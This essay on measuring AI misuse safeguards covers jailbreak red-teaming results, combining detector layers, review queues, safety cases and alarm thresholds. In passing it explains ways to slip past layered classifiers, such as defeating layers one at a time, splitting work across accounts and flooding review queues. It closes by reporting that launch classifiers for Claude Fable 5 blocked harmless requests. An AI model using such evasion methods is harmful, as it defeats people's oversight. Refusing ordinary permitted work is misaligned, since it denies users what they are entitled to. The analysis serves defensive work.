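### Why a discovery rate is not a miss rate

Cunningham and colleagues at one point call the 0.005 per thousand a "detection rate", which is confusing because elsewhere the term means 1 − m. Their number is the rate at which people discovered high-risk vulnerabilities. Reading it as a miss rate gives an absurd result, because the invented service, which gets 100 attacks a day, would then miss only one every five and a half years.

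The numerator counts methods, whereas a miss rate counts requests. A method counts once even if it gets a thousand harmful answers, and it doesn't count at all if it gets only five of the eight questions answered, even though the classifiers missed all five requests.

The denominator is different too. It includes every query from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, and some of those queries were probably harmless experiments. At 114 queries an hour, most were presumably small variations on earlier ones. If participants had doubled their total queries by adding variations that failed, the discovery rate would have halved with the same classifiers.

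The miss rate measures how much effort it takes to find a way past the detector. This helps the service judge how many people could find one, but once someone has, using it again takes little effort. The service would then need to know how quickly it notices the new method and blocks it.

This kind of red-teaming also mainly tests blocking. Participants had permission to attack and could continue after thousands of refusals. An outsider who did the same would trigger thousands of alerts, so a service that acts on alerts should be harder to break than the bounty results suggest.

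### Seeded tests and outside reports

An operator can also test the detector by sending its own attacks through the live service and checking whether they raise alerts. About 385 such attacks are enough to measure a miss rate m of 10% to within three percentage points.

Seeded tests check the whole path from request to alert, not just the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that software bugs around the classifiers could be as useful to an attacker as a jailbreak. Similarly, a setting on Anthropic's contractor platforms had switched the classifiers off for nearly a year. One seeded attack a day on those platforms could have exposed the problem on the first day.

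The weakness of seeded tests is that someone has to write the attacks. If the operator takes them from the same collection it used to train the detector, the measured miss rate m will be too low. And no seeded test covers a method the operator hasn't thought of.

Outside reports can fill part of that gap, because they come from people who noticed an attack in some other way. Two of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's threat report were discovered through tips, one from a group that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner and the other from OpenAI, which had seen similar activity on its own platform.

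Two tips in nine cases don't mean that Anthropic misses 22% of operations, because the report leaves out operations that nobody noticed. A better method is to take only the cases that outsiders reported and count how many the operator had already found. If outsiders report 20 attackers and the detector had flagged 15 of them, its detection rate for attackers of that kind is about 75%. This works only if outsiders and the detector notice attackers independently. A clumsy operation is probably easier for both to spot, which makes the estimate too high.

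### Searching unflagged traffic

At the invented service, reading randomly chosen requests that the detector passed is an impractical way to find missed attacks. Only about one in a million of these requests is an attack, so a reviewer would have to read about 3 million of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 3 minutes each, that would take 150,000 hours, or about 96 working years.

That assumes the reviewer recognises the attack. If reviewers recognise only 78% of attacks, they need to review about 3.8 million requests. They would also mistake some harmless requests for attacks, and even one such mistake per thousand requests would produce about 3,800 false alarms alongside the real attack.

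A smaller sample gives almost no information about m. If reviewers read 1,000 random unflagged requests and find no attacks, then by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of unflagged traffic could still be attacks. For a service that actually misses 10 attacks a day, that upper limit would be 30,000 a day.

Attacks are easier to find among requests that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged requests each day contain four of the 10 missed attacks. One in 2,500 of those requests is then an attack, and about 7,500 reviews give a 95% chance of finding one. These reviews take 375 hours, and random sampling would take 400 times as much work.

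Such a sample can show the effect of lowering the threshold slightly. In this example, flagging the extra 10,000 requests would reduce m from 10% to 6% and roughly double the number of alerts. The sample can't show how many attacks the detector misses in total, because the other six missed attacks score too low to appear in it. Those six may well include the most skilful attacks, since skilful attackers try to make their requests look harmless.

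Reviewers can also estimate m directly by reading the unflagged requests of accounts that turned out to be hostile. If a confirmed attacker sent 20 attacks and the detector flagged 18, reviewers can find the two misses in that account's history. Repeating this for many attackers gives an estimate of m with little work. But the estimate includes only attackers with at least one alert, so it leaves out anyone who evaded the detector every time.

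### Campaigns made of ordinary requests

Sometimes no single request warrants a flag. Anthropic describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The manager asked for supplier searches, tender documents and emails requesting price quotes. Anthropic writes that each request seemed "individually mundane". The purpose was much clearer in briefings the manager wrote for a director, which described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

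A detector that judges each email separately could have a very low miss rate m on standard tests and still miss nearly all of this, because the evidence is in the combination of requests. Lowering its threshold would mostly flag other people's purchasing emails.

In a second case, an Iranian user was building software to spy on people in Iran, with the work spread over 16 organisations of one user each. Claude refused nine in ten of the openly malicious requests, which matches the invented detector's 90%. But Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the work into small pieces that each resembled ordinary web development. A test made up only of openly malicious requests would have produced the 90% figure without measuring how the safeguards handled those pieces.

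The odds calculation from the first section shows how weak evidence can add up. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to a campaign, and each of its requests is 1.5 times as likely to come from such a campaign as from an ordinary user. If the requests are independent evidence, the odds multiply by 1.5 each time:

| Requests seen together | Chance that the account belongs to a campaign |
|---|---|
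| 1 | 0.0015% |
| 10 | 0.06% |
| 20 | 3% |
| 30 | 66% |

Thirty requests together would justify a review, even though none would justify an alert on its own. If the attacker spreads them over three accounts and the operator doesn't link the accounts, each account stays at 0.06%.

As with the toxicologist's repeated alerts, more requests of the same kind add little evidence, because a legitimate purchasing manager also sends 30 requests for quotes. Different kinds of evidence are more useful, such as a request to hide the final customer, a connection through a foreign server to get around a regional block, and a link to an account the operator has already banned.

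Even the full set of conversations isn't enough to detect some campaigns. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and according to Anthropic the deception wasn't visible inside any exchange. Recognising it required knowing that the apps advertised their users as real people.

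### What the operator has to keep

An operator can combine 30 requests only if it still has some record of the first when the last arrives. In one case in Anthropic's report, a researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. An operator that deleted everything after a day would have seen only fragments of that plan.

Some attackers look for services that keep no records. The platform for virologists sent its customers' requests through a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't store the conversations. After the bans, its customers continued to reach Claude through partners with the same arrangement. Anthropic concluded that offering advanced biological capabilities safely requires checking who the user is and having at least basic data retention.

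These cases, which Anthropic chose itself, support the point that nobody can reconstruct a campaign from conversations that no longer exist, but they don't show how much retention is enough. Stored records also let an operator search for earlier uses of a newly discovered attack method and find some that its detector missed.

Storing requests mainly burdens harmless users. If the invented service kept every request for 30 days, it would hold 300 million requests, of which about 3,000 were attacks. It could instead store only a running score for each account, which is all the calculation above requires. But then a reviewer couldn't check a high score against the text of the requests, and the service couldn't search old traffic for a newly discovered pattern.

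Records don't ensure that detection comes in time either. In the calculation above, the chance of detection doesn't pass 50% until the 29th request, and a campaign that needs only 20 requests has finished by then. Anthropic banned a user, probably a consultant, who had used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, but the ban didn't affect the system, which ran on local computers with other AI models.

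## How do miss rates combine across several layers?

An attack that gets past the detector can still fail. The model may refuse to answer, another check may block the finished answer, or a reviewer may close the account before the attacker has everything they need. Security engineers use the term "defence in depth" for arranging several safeguards so that one may stop an attack that another missed.

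Suppose the invented service has three layers that each check every request. They miss 10%, 20% and 30% of attacks, and an attack succeeds only if all three miss it. If their errors are independent, the miss rates multiply:

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006

With 100 attacks a day, 0.6 get through on average, or three every five days.

Suppose that every attack the best layer misses also defeats the other two. Then 10 attacks a day get through, and the two weaker layers add nothing. The three miss rates are the same in both cases, so an operator who tests each layer separately can't tell whether 0.6 or 10 attacks succeed. The total can't exceed 10, because every successful attack has to get past the best layer, but it can fall below 0.6, even to zero, if the layers have different weaknesses.

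### What independence requires

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the general formula for two detectors, A and B:

joint miss rate = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A is the chance that A misses a particular attack, and Q_A is the average of θ_A over all the attacks the service receives. The covariance is positive if attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B.

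For example, suppose half of all attacks are plain and half are disguised. Every detector in this table misses 10% of attacks on average, and for any one attack, A's and B's errors are independent:

| | A misses (plain / disguised) | B misses (plain / disguised) | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weakness | 2% / 18% | 2% / 18% | 1.64% |
| Opposite weaknesses | 2% / 18% | 18% / 2% | 0.36% |

Multiplying the average miss rates gives 1%, which is wrong for both pairs. The difference between the pairs grows if attackers learn that disguise works and stop sending plain attacks. The pair with the same weakness then misses 3.24% of attacks, while the other pair still misses 0.36%.

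Littlewood and Strigini also derive an upper bound on the combined miss rate that doesn't require knowing the covariance. To calculate it, an operator takes the better detector's miss rate for each type of attack, then averages these rates over the types. For the pair with opposite weaknesses, the bound is 2%, even if their errors overlap completely within each type. An operator who knew only each detector's average miss rate could guarantee no better than 10%. This is a good reason to measure miss rates separately for each type of attack, although the bound can't cover untested types.

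### Why layers fail together

Developers often train several classifiers on the same examples. If those examples contain no attacks in a certain language or code, all the classifiers may miss such attacks. Layers can also miss the same attacks because they see the same information. Three classifiers that each read one conversation at a time will all miss a campaign that an attacker has spread over 30 accounts.

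Failures also coincide in ordinary software. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini review, programmers wrote different versions of a program in the hope that the versions wouldn't fail on the same inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, though combining them was still much more reliable, on average, than using one.

Attackers make the overlap worse because they don't choose attacks at random. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find web addresses. Breaking into all 13 takes about 13 times the effort of breaking into one if the attacker has to guess a separate password for each, but hardly any extra effort if the attacker finds a flaw in software that they all run.

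An attacker may also be able to defeat the layers one at a time. If three independent layers miss 10%, 20% and 30% of attacks, about one random attack in 167 gets past all three. But if the attacker can tell which layer stopped an attempt and can keep using a trick that works, they need on average 10 attempts to beat the first layer, 5 for the second and about 3 for the third, or about 18 in total. Giving the same refusal message whichever layer stopped the attempt would make this harder.

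Littlewood and Strigini describe three ways to reduce the overlap between layers' misses. "Separation" keeps the layers from sharing causes of failure, for example by having different teams build them, and can at best make their errors independent. "Forced diversity" requires the layers to use different methods. "Tailored diversity" makes each layer strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others, and could in theory reduce joint misses to zero. An AI service could tailor its defences by adding a check on whole accounts to catch attackers who split their work into harmless-looking requests.

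### Evidence from antivirus software

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues note in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* that empirical evidence on how well diverse defences work is rare. Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues report one of the larger experiments in *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (2009). They tested 32 antivirus engines on 1,599 malicious programs that decoy computers had collected over about six months in 2008. The online service VirusTotal ran the engines on each program daily for at least 30 days.

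The best single engine missed 0.027% of these tests. Gashi and colleagues then looked at all 496 possible pairs of engines, counting a detection if either engine raised an alarm. Of these pairs, 163 did better than the best single engine, including 91 that missed nothing. The other two-thirds did no better than the best single engine.

The quality of the engines mattered as well as the differences between them:

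| Engines in the pair | Pairs | Pairs that missed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Two strong (each missed under 0.6%) | 91 | 46 |
| One strong, one weak | 84 | 11 |
| Two weak (each missed 23% to 98%) | 15 | 0 |

The strong engines' errors were not independent. If they were, any two of these engines would both miss less than 0.0036% of tests (0.6% of 0.6%). For ten of the 91 strong pairs, the share of tests missed by both engines was between 0.1% and 1%, at least 28 times as much.

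The gains might not carry over to other attacks. About two-thirds of the programs were probably variants that malware produces by rewriting itself, and these belonged to only 81 families. VirusTotal also shares poorly detected programs with all the antivirus companies, so the companies partly built their engines from the same examples. Gashi and colleagues tested only the component that matches known malware signatures, and they didn't measure false alarms, which a second engine would probably increase.

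### Evidence from jailbreak classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether different kinds of jailbreak classifier make different mistakes. They compared a probe, which reads the protected model's activations, with two separate language models that read the text. For each pair of classifiers, they calculated a rank correlation, which is high when both rank the same jailbreak attempts in a similar order from least to most suspicious.

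The probe correlated less with the larger language model than the two language models did with each other. Combining the probe with the larger model reduced successful attacks substantially, while combining the two language models helped only modestly. The probe learned from the same examples as the others, so its different method apparently gave it some different information.

The rank correlation supports mixing kinds of detector, but it doesn't measure the joint miss rate. It is calculated over all the jailbreak attempts, whereas the joint miss rate depends on the few that both classifiers score as harmless. The jailbreaks also came from people who weren't attacking this particular combination of classifiers.

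In a cascade, the second classifier receives only what the first flags, so the two miss rates don't multiply even if the errors are independent.

### The price in false alerts

Suppose each of the invented service's three layers has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and any of them can raise an alert. On ten million requests a day, the service could then get up to 30,000 false alerts. Reviewing them at 3 minutes each would take 1,500 hours a day. The service could instead require two or all three layers to agree:

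| Layers that must flag a request | Missed attacks a day, independent errors | Missed attacks a day, overlapping errors | False alerts a day, independent errors | False alerts a day, overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.6 | 10 | 29,970 | 10,000 |
| Any two | 9.8 | 20 | 30 | 10,000 |
| All three | 49.6 | 30 | 0.01 | 10,000 |

("Overlapping" here means that all three wrongly flag the same harmless requests, and that each layer misses everything a better layer misses.)

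If the layers' errors are independent, a service that requires two layers to agree misses about as many attacks as it would with its best layer alone, but gets 30 false alerts a day instead of 10,000. In practice, false alerts probably overlap a good deal, since detectors tend to wrongly flag the same requests. In the worst case, where exactly two layers flag every wrongly flagged request, there would be 15,000 false alerts a day.

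If any layer can raise an alert, layers whose errors overlap miss more attacks but raise fewer false alerts than independent layers would. An operator who assumes independence will therefore expect too few successful attacks and too many false alerts. Before adding layers, the operator should check how many attacks the original detector would miss if it were allowed to raise 30,000 false alerts a day, because lowering its threshold may be cheaper than building two more detectors.

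### Human review as a layer

When a person has to act on an alert, the detector and the reviewer don't give the service two separate chances to stop an attack. Both have to succeed, and the reviewer has to reach the case in time:

effective detection rate = detection rate × share reviewed in time × reviewer sensitivity

Suppose the detector catches 90% of attacks, reviewers open 60% of those cases in time, and they recognise 80% of the attacks they open. The effective detection rate is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 43%. A detector with a miss rate of 10% is then part of a service that loses 57% of attacks:

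| Of 100 attacks | Lost | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Detector doesn't flag them | 10 | 90 |
| Nobody reviews them in time | 36 | 54 |
| Reviewer dismisses them | 11 | 43 |

A perfect detector would raise the rate to only 48%, and perfect reviewers would raise it to 54%. Reviewing every case in time would raise it to 72%, so this service should work on its queue first.

Each of the three rates has to describe the attacks that reach its step. If reviewers open the highest-scoring alerts first, they may see 80% of the flagged attacks while opening only 60% of all alerts. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of skilful attacks that barely scored above the threshold than of the obvious attacks in a training set.

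Adding detectors can lower the effective detection rate. Suppose reviewers have time for 10,090 cases a day, which is every alert from the original detector. The effective rate is then 0.9 × 1 × 0.8, or 72%. The service then adds the two weaker layers and lets any detector raise an alert. If their errors are independent, the detectors together catch 99.4% of attacks, but they raise about 30,070 alerts. Reviewers have time to open only a third of those alerts, so if they choose at random, the effective detection rate falls to 27%.

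The service could avoid this by having reviewers start with requests that at least two layers flagged. There would be only about 120 of these a day, including 90 attacks. If reviewers spent the rest of their time on the other alerts, the effective rate would be about 75%, slightly better than with one detector. This estimate still assumes that the layers' false alerts are independent. If all three layers wrongly flag the same requests, their agreement is weaker evidence of an attack.

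### Stopping an attack or finding it later

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists two groups of defences against people using a model for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first group can stop an answer, and consists of the model's training to refuse harmful requests and the classifiers on its inputs and outputs. The second group is meant to detect jailbreaks that get past the first, and consists of a bug bounty, outside threat researchers, red-teaming and slower classifiers that check conversations afterwards.

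Later checks can't take back an answer, so their value depends on how much more time the attacker needs. Suppose 10 of the invented service's 100 daily attacks get past the blocking layers, and later checks find 80% of those within a week. If each attack is part of a month-long project, the service can interrupt eight of the ten. If each attacker needs only one answer, all ten succeed, although the service may detect eight of them afterward.

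Anthropic mainly considered attackers who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It acknowledged that someone might instead get a detailed plan quickly and carry it out without further help. Later detection would then be much less useful.

By February 2026, Anthropic had given lower priority to checks run after the conversation because it hadn't found them actionable enough (*Risk Report*, 2026). A few months later, it started using self-assessment, a cheaper check of this kind.

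### From a tolerable number to a plan

An operator can start with the number of successful attacks it is willing to accept and work backwards. Suppose the invented service decides to accept one a day, or 1% of attacks. It could divide this among three layers as follows:

| Layer | Attacks that reach it | Share it may miss | Attacks that get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own refusal | 100 | 10% | 10 |
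| Automatic check of the answer | 10 | 25% | 2.5 |
| Account review before the attacker finishes | 2.5 | 40% | 1 |

These miss rates multiply exactly, even if the layers aren't independent, because each rate covers only the attacks that got past the earlier layers. The answer check has to catch 75% of the attacks that the model failed to refuse, which will probably be harder than catching 75% of all attacks. The figure for account review includes the effects of queue delays and reviewer mistakes.

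The service should then test the layers together. If none of 300 independent test attacks succeeds, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on the share that succeed. But a system that lets through exactly 1% would probably fail this test, because three of the 300 attacks would succeed on average. With 1,000 attacks, up to four can succeed and the upper bound is still below 1%. Variations on one method don't count as independent attacks. The testers should be free to adapt, so they can try to defeat the layers one by one.

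Defence in depth can hide a broken layer. Suppose there are 100 attacks a day and three layers with independent errors and miss rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Losing the best layer raises successful attacks from 0.6 to 6 a day. The remaining layers still flag 94 attacks instead of 99.4, a difference that would be easy to overlook among thousands of false alerts. The operator should therefore count each layer's alerts separately and regularly send every layer test attacks it should catch.

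A layer can also fail partially. One of the antivirus engines that Gashi and colleagues tested stopped recognising 586 of the 1,599 programs after it had detected them. They suggest that companies may sometimes delete a signature because it causes false alarms. An operator who suppresses false alerts could create the same problem.

Anthropic checks for classifiers that have stopped working by regularly sending identical test prompts to its own platform and to the Amazon and Google cloud services that offer its models, then verifying that all three block the same content. The check was in place by February 2026, but the classifiers on the contractor platforms stayed off until April. Either the check didn't cover those platforms or it didn't catch the problem.

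A shared setting, such as the one that disabled those classifiers, can matter more than the miss rates. Suppose one setting turns off all three of the invented service's layers for 1% of the year, or about three and a half days. Even if the layers' errors are otherwise independent, successful attacks rise from an average of 0.6 to 1.6 a day, and nearly two-thirds of them happen during the outage, when better classifiers wouldn't help.

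### A safety case with a number

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds for AI misuse. A developer can argue that the model isn't capable of giving dangerous help, or that safeguards keep people from getting it.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) make the second kind of argument for a hypothetical developer. They estimate how much time the safeguards add to an attacker's project and whether the attacker would still finish it, rather than multiplying miss rates.

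The developer first pays a red team to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The team attacks the model's refusals and the classifiers together, so the result already includes any overlap between them. Account bans would interrupt the test too often, so a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. If a red-teamer needs 30 hours and would have lost six accounts, each taking 5 hours to replace, the developer counts 60 hours.

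The developer then shifts the attacker's timeline:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of harmful requests, Q is the number the attacker would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get past the safeguards. With safeguards, the attacker takes E(r) days longer to reach the same chance of success (p_post) that they would have reached after r/Q days without them (p_pre).

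Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and makes two requests a day, so the project takes 30 days. Evading the safeguards adds 40 days, for a total of 70. Suppose 20 people try each year, of whom 10 would persist for 30 days but only 2 for 70, and 5% of those who finish succeed. The safeguards then reduce the expected number of successes from 0.5 to 0.1 a year. The developer multiplies the 0.1 by the damage per success and subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI model. If the result is below a threshold set in advance, the developer can release the model.

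The red team keeps working after the release, because new jailbreaks can appear at any time. The developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the threshold. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard at once. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the threshold. Both the numbers and the one-month deadline are illustrative.

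This approach depends on attacks taking a long time. Clymer and colleagues count a project as a misuse attempt only if it takes more than two weeks, and they leave faster attacks as an open problem. Their model also treats time as the only obstacle the AI affects. An attacker who buys a working jailbreak could skip most of the 40 days, so they want the red team to search black markets too.

### A safety case without a total

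In 2025, Anthropic assessed whether its safeguards met its own standard by identifying the most likely ways to misuse the model and arguing that the safeguards put significant obstacles in their way. It set no numerical limit on the risk because, it wrote, nobody could base an estimate on solid real-world statistics.

In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version of the classifiers on one question about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight questions, and each of them took at least 33 hours. The version Anthropic planned to release blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming.

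Anthropic also tested how well it could repair the classifiers by training a new one on variations of attacks from the first half of a red-teaming exercise. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building and testing the new classifier took less than three hours, although releasing one could take days. The new classifier also wrongly flagged 21.5% of one set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%.

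From this and other evidence, Anthropic estimated that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak for most dangerous questions would be available on at most 10–20% of days. This is close to a miss rate for the whole system, measured in days instead of requests, but Anthropic reached it by judgement rather than by calculating it from the separate results.

In the 2026 report, Anthropic said it knew of no such public jailbreak since May 2025, which is better than it had predicted. Some may have gone undetected, a limitation Anthropic acknowledged about its searches of private forums. It also said that fixing jailbreaks it had learned about privately took longer than it had hoped.

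The 2025 report lists six other routes, including finding a private jailbreak, misusing a trusted customer's account and stealing the model. Anthropic considered each unlikely but didn't estimate the chance that at least one would succeed. If each had a 5% chance of succeeding in a given year, independently of the others, that chance would be 26%. Improving the classifiers would not make some of these routes any harder. By February 2026, one life-sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 people from the classifiers.

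### Are the inputs too uncertain to add up?

Anthropic doesn't set a numerical limit because nobody knows how many people will try to build a weapon with an AI model's help, how long they will persist or how many would succeed. This is a serious objection to the whole calculation, since multiplying several guesses can give a precise-looking total that is wrong by a factor of a hundred. Even with exact miss rates, the three-layer example could be wrong by a factor of 17, depending on how the errors overlap.

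Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their model's inputs are highly uncertain, but think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. They warn against relying on it when the conclusion depends heavily on its details. Using pessimistic values throughout is only a partial solution, because an estimate that constantly triggers alarms would burden developers needlessly.

Littlewood and Strigini answered a similar objection from computer security, that probability doesn't apply to deliberate attacks. Probability can describe the defender's uncertainty about what an attacker will do, even if the attacker knows exactly. Someone who calls a system "sufficiently secure" has already made a judgement about how likely an attack is to succeed. Writing down the numbers lets other people see which assumptions the judgement depends on and challenge them.

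Their reply is convincing for comparing defences, because such comparisons often hold for a wide range of inputs. In the review example, opening every case in time would multiply the effective detection rate by 1/0.6, or 1.67, while a perfect detector would multiply it by only 1/0.9, or 1.11. These multipliers are the same whether reviewers recognise 50% or 95% of attacks. The reply is much less convincing for a claim that the yearly risk of catastrophe is below a certain number, since that risk depends directly on how many people will try to cause one.

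## Where should the alarm threshold be set?

So far the invented service has had a single threshold, with f = 0.1% and m = 10%. Before moving it, the operator has to decide how many extra false alerts one more detected attack is worth.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's detection rate, 1 − m, against its false-positive rate, f, at each possible threshold. When the threshold is above every score, the detector flags nothing and both rates are zero. Both rise as the threshold falls, until the detector flags everything and both are 100%. A good detector's curve climbs steeply at first because attacks get most of the highest scores. It flattens later because catching each remaining attack means flagging more and more harmless requests.

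### The cost of one more attack

Suppose a review costs $2, which is $40 an hour at 3 minutes a case, and reviewers recognise every attack they open. Five points on the service's curve might look like this:

| f | Attacks found, of 100 | Alerts a day | Average cost per attack found | Cost of each extra attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 70 | 1,070 | $31 | $31 |
| 0.05% | 84 | 5,084 | $121 | $573 |
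| 0.1% (current) | 90 | 10,090 | $224 | $1,669 |
| 0.2% | 94 | 20,094 | $428 | $5,002 |
| 0.5% | 97 | 50,097 | $1,033 | $20,002 |

Lowering the threshold one setting from its current level adds 10,000 false alerts and finds four more attacks. The average cost of finding an attack rises only from $224 to $428, but each of those four costs about $5,000 to find.

If finding an attack is worth $1,000 to the operator, the service should not lower its threshold, because it would spend another $20,008 a day to find four more attacks worth $4,000 in total. The average cost per attack still looks low at the lower threshold because it includes the first 90 attacks, which cost less to find and which the service pays for either way. At $1,000 an attack, the service should instead raise its threshold to f = 0.05%, because the last six attacks it now finds cost $1,669 each.

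The general rule follows from the same comparison. Write C_false for the cost of a false alarm and C_miss for the cost of a missed attack. The average cost of mistakes per request is

f(1 − π) × C_false + mπ × C_miss

If the operator lowers the threshold slightly, f rises by a small amount Δf and the detection rate by Δd. The extra false alarms cost Δf(1 − π) × C_false, and the extra detections save Δd × π × C_miss. Lowering the threshold pays until the two are equal, which happens where

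Δd / Δf = [(1 − π) / π] × (C_false / C_miss)

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. Between f = 0.1% and f = 0.2%, the invented detector's slope is 0.04 / 0.001, or 40. Setting the right side to 40 gives a C_miss of about 2,500 times C_false, or $5,000 if each review costs $2. If a miss is 2,500 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should accept up to 2,500 extra false alarms for each extra attack found. The required slope rises as attacks become rarer, so an operator with a lower base rate needs a stricter threshold even at the same costs.

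### Ignoring every alarm, or none

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, also let the operator disregard the detector. With C for the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, their expected cost for each setting is

min[Cmπ, (1 − f)(1 − π)] + min[C(1 − m)π, f(1 − π)]

The first minimum covers events without an alarm. The operator can ignore them and accept the losses from missed attacks, or respond to all of them and accept the expense of needless responses. The second minimum covers events with an alarm, which the operator can also ignore or respond to. The best setting on the ROC curve is the one with the lowest sum of the two minimums.

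They worked through an example with C = 500 and a detector similar to one from the 1998 DARPA evaluation. That test simulated an Air Force base's network, with 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 sessions a day. The best setting had an f of 0.015% and a detection rate of 72%, which would give about 99 false alarms and 31 detected intrusions a day. The 12 missed intrusions account for 98% of the remaining cost, but lowering the threshold would add more than 500 false alarms for each additional intrusion detected.

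With the same detector and costs, the operator should ignore every alarm if fewer than about one session in 15 million is an intrusion. If more than 0.71% of sessions are intrusions, it's cheaper to treat every session as one. The invented service should ignore its alerts if a missed attack costs less than about 111 needless reviews, or $222. The average cost per attack is useful for deciding whether the current alerts are worth reviewing at all.

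Ulvila and Gaffney also reject the area under the ROC curve as a measure of a detector, because the value of a better curve depends on C and π. One of their two detectors had the better curve throughout. At C = 500, its advantage was largest when 0.42% of sessions were intrusions and disappeared above 0.71%, where the operator would respond to everything anyway. C is hard to estimate in practice because companies rarely share what their mistakes cost. Ulvila and Gaffney advise each organisation to estimate its own costs instead of relying on industry surveys.

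An operator can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses how long to wait after an alarm before acting against a user. The optimal policy is hard to implement, so the paper also derives a "myopic" policy, which in this kind of problem means one that looks only a short step ahead. In simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the optimal one and did better than common alternatives, including acting after a fixed number of alarms.

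Waiting for a second alert before closing an account can help. Suppose that, in the invented service, wrongly closing an account costs $50 and an attacker does $100 of damage an hour. With independent errors, as in the earlier example, an account with one alert has a 0.9% chance of being hostile, so waiting an hour costs 90 cents on average and closing the account costs nearly $50. After a second alert the chance is 89%, so waiting costs $89 and closing the account costs $5.50. Waiting does not stop an attacker who needs only one answer from the service.

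### Fixed threshold or fixed number of cases

The $2 price applies only if the service can buy more review time. Suppose its reviewers can open at most 10,090 cases a day. If the operator lowers the threshold to f = 0.2%, about 20,094 alerts arrive and reviewers open half of them. If they worked in order of arrival, they would find about 47 attacks a day instead of 90. If they started with the highest scores, they would open the same cases as before, so the lower threshold would change nothing. With capacity fixed, each extra review displaces another, and the service loses whatever the displaced review would have found.

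An operator with a fixed team could therefore drop the threshold and have reviewers open the 10,090 highest-scoring cases each day. Using the detector's curve from the table, the two policies compare as follows:

| | Fixed threshold (f = 0.1%) | Fixed number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day, 100 attacks | 10,090 cases, 90 attacks found | 10,090 cases, 90 found |
| Half the traffic, 50 attacks | 5,045 cases, 45 found | 10,090 cases, 47 found |
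| Surge, 10,000 attacks | 18,990 cases, 9,000 found if reviewers can open them all | 10,090 cases, about 7,500 found |

Reviewing a fixed number of the highest-scoring cases makes the workload predictable and uses spare time on quiet days. It also finds more attacks in a surge if the team can't grow. If reviewers can open only 10,090 of the 18,990 cases, they would find about 4,800 attacks by working in order of arrival, compared with 7,500 by starting with the highest scores.

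Reviewing a fixed number of cases each day raises the effective threshold during a surge in attacks, when the operator has good reason to lower it. With 10,000 attacks a day, raising the false-positive rate f from 0.1% to 0.2% would find 400 more attacks at about $52 each, instead of the usual $5,000. The operator should bring in more reviewers at that point, but the size of the queue doesn't reveal the surge because it always contains 10,090 cases. The operator can avoid this problem by opening cases in order of score, counting all alerts above a fixed threshold, and calling in more reviewers when the count is unusually high. The count would also help reveal someone who floods the queue with high-scoring junk to push a real attack below the cutoff.

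### Costs outside the review team

A false alarm can cost much more than its review. Ulvila and Gaffney's costs include the harm to users whose computers slow down during an investigation. At an AI service, a user may lose an answer or an afternoon's work, and some will switch to a competitor. If each false alert costs users $3 on top of the $2 review, catching each of the four extra attacks costs about $12,500.

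When a classifier acts automatically, users may bear nearly all the burden of a false alarm. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is an example of how large that burden can become even without a review queue.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a flagged request in its apps goes to a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. API developers get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic prioritized coverage over precision to launch sooner, and planned to improve precision later.

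Users complained almost immediately. *It blocked us at 'hello'* describes bug reports about a session blocked after the single word "hello!" and a refusal to edit a security architect's résumé. An immunologist wrote that the word "cancer" set off the biosecurity filter. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

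An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) said it had been necessary to be "overly conservative" and block most biology queries. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

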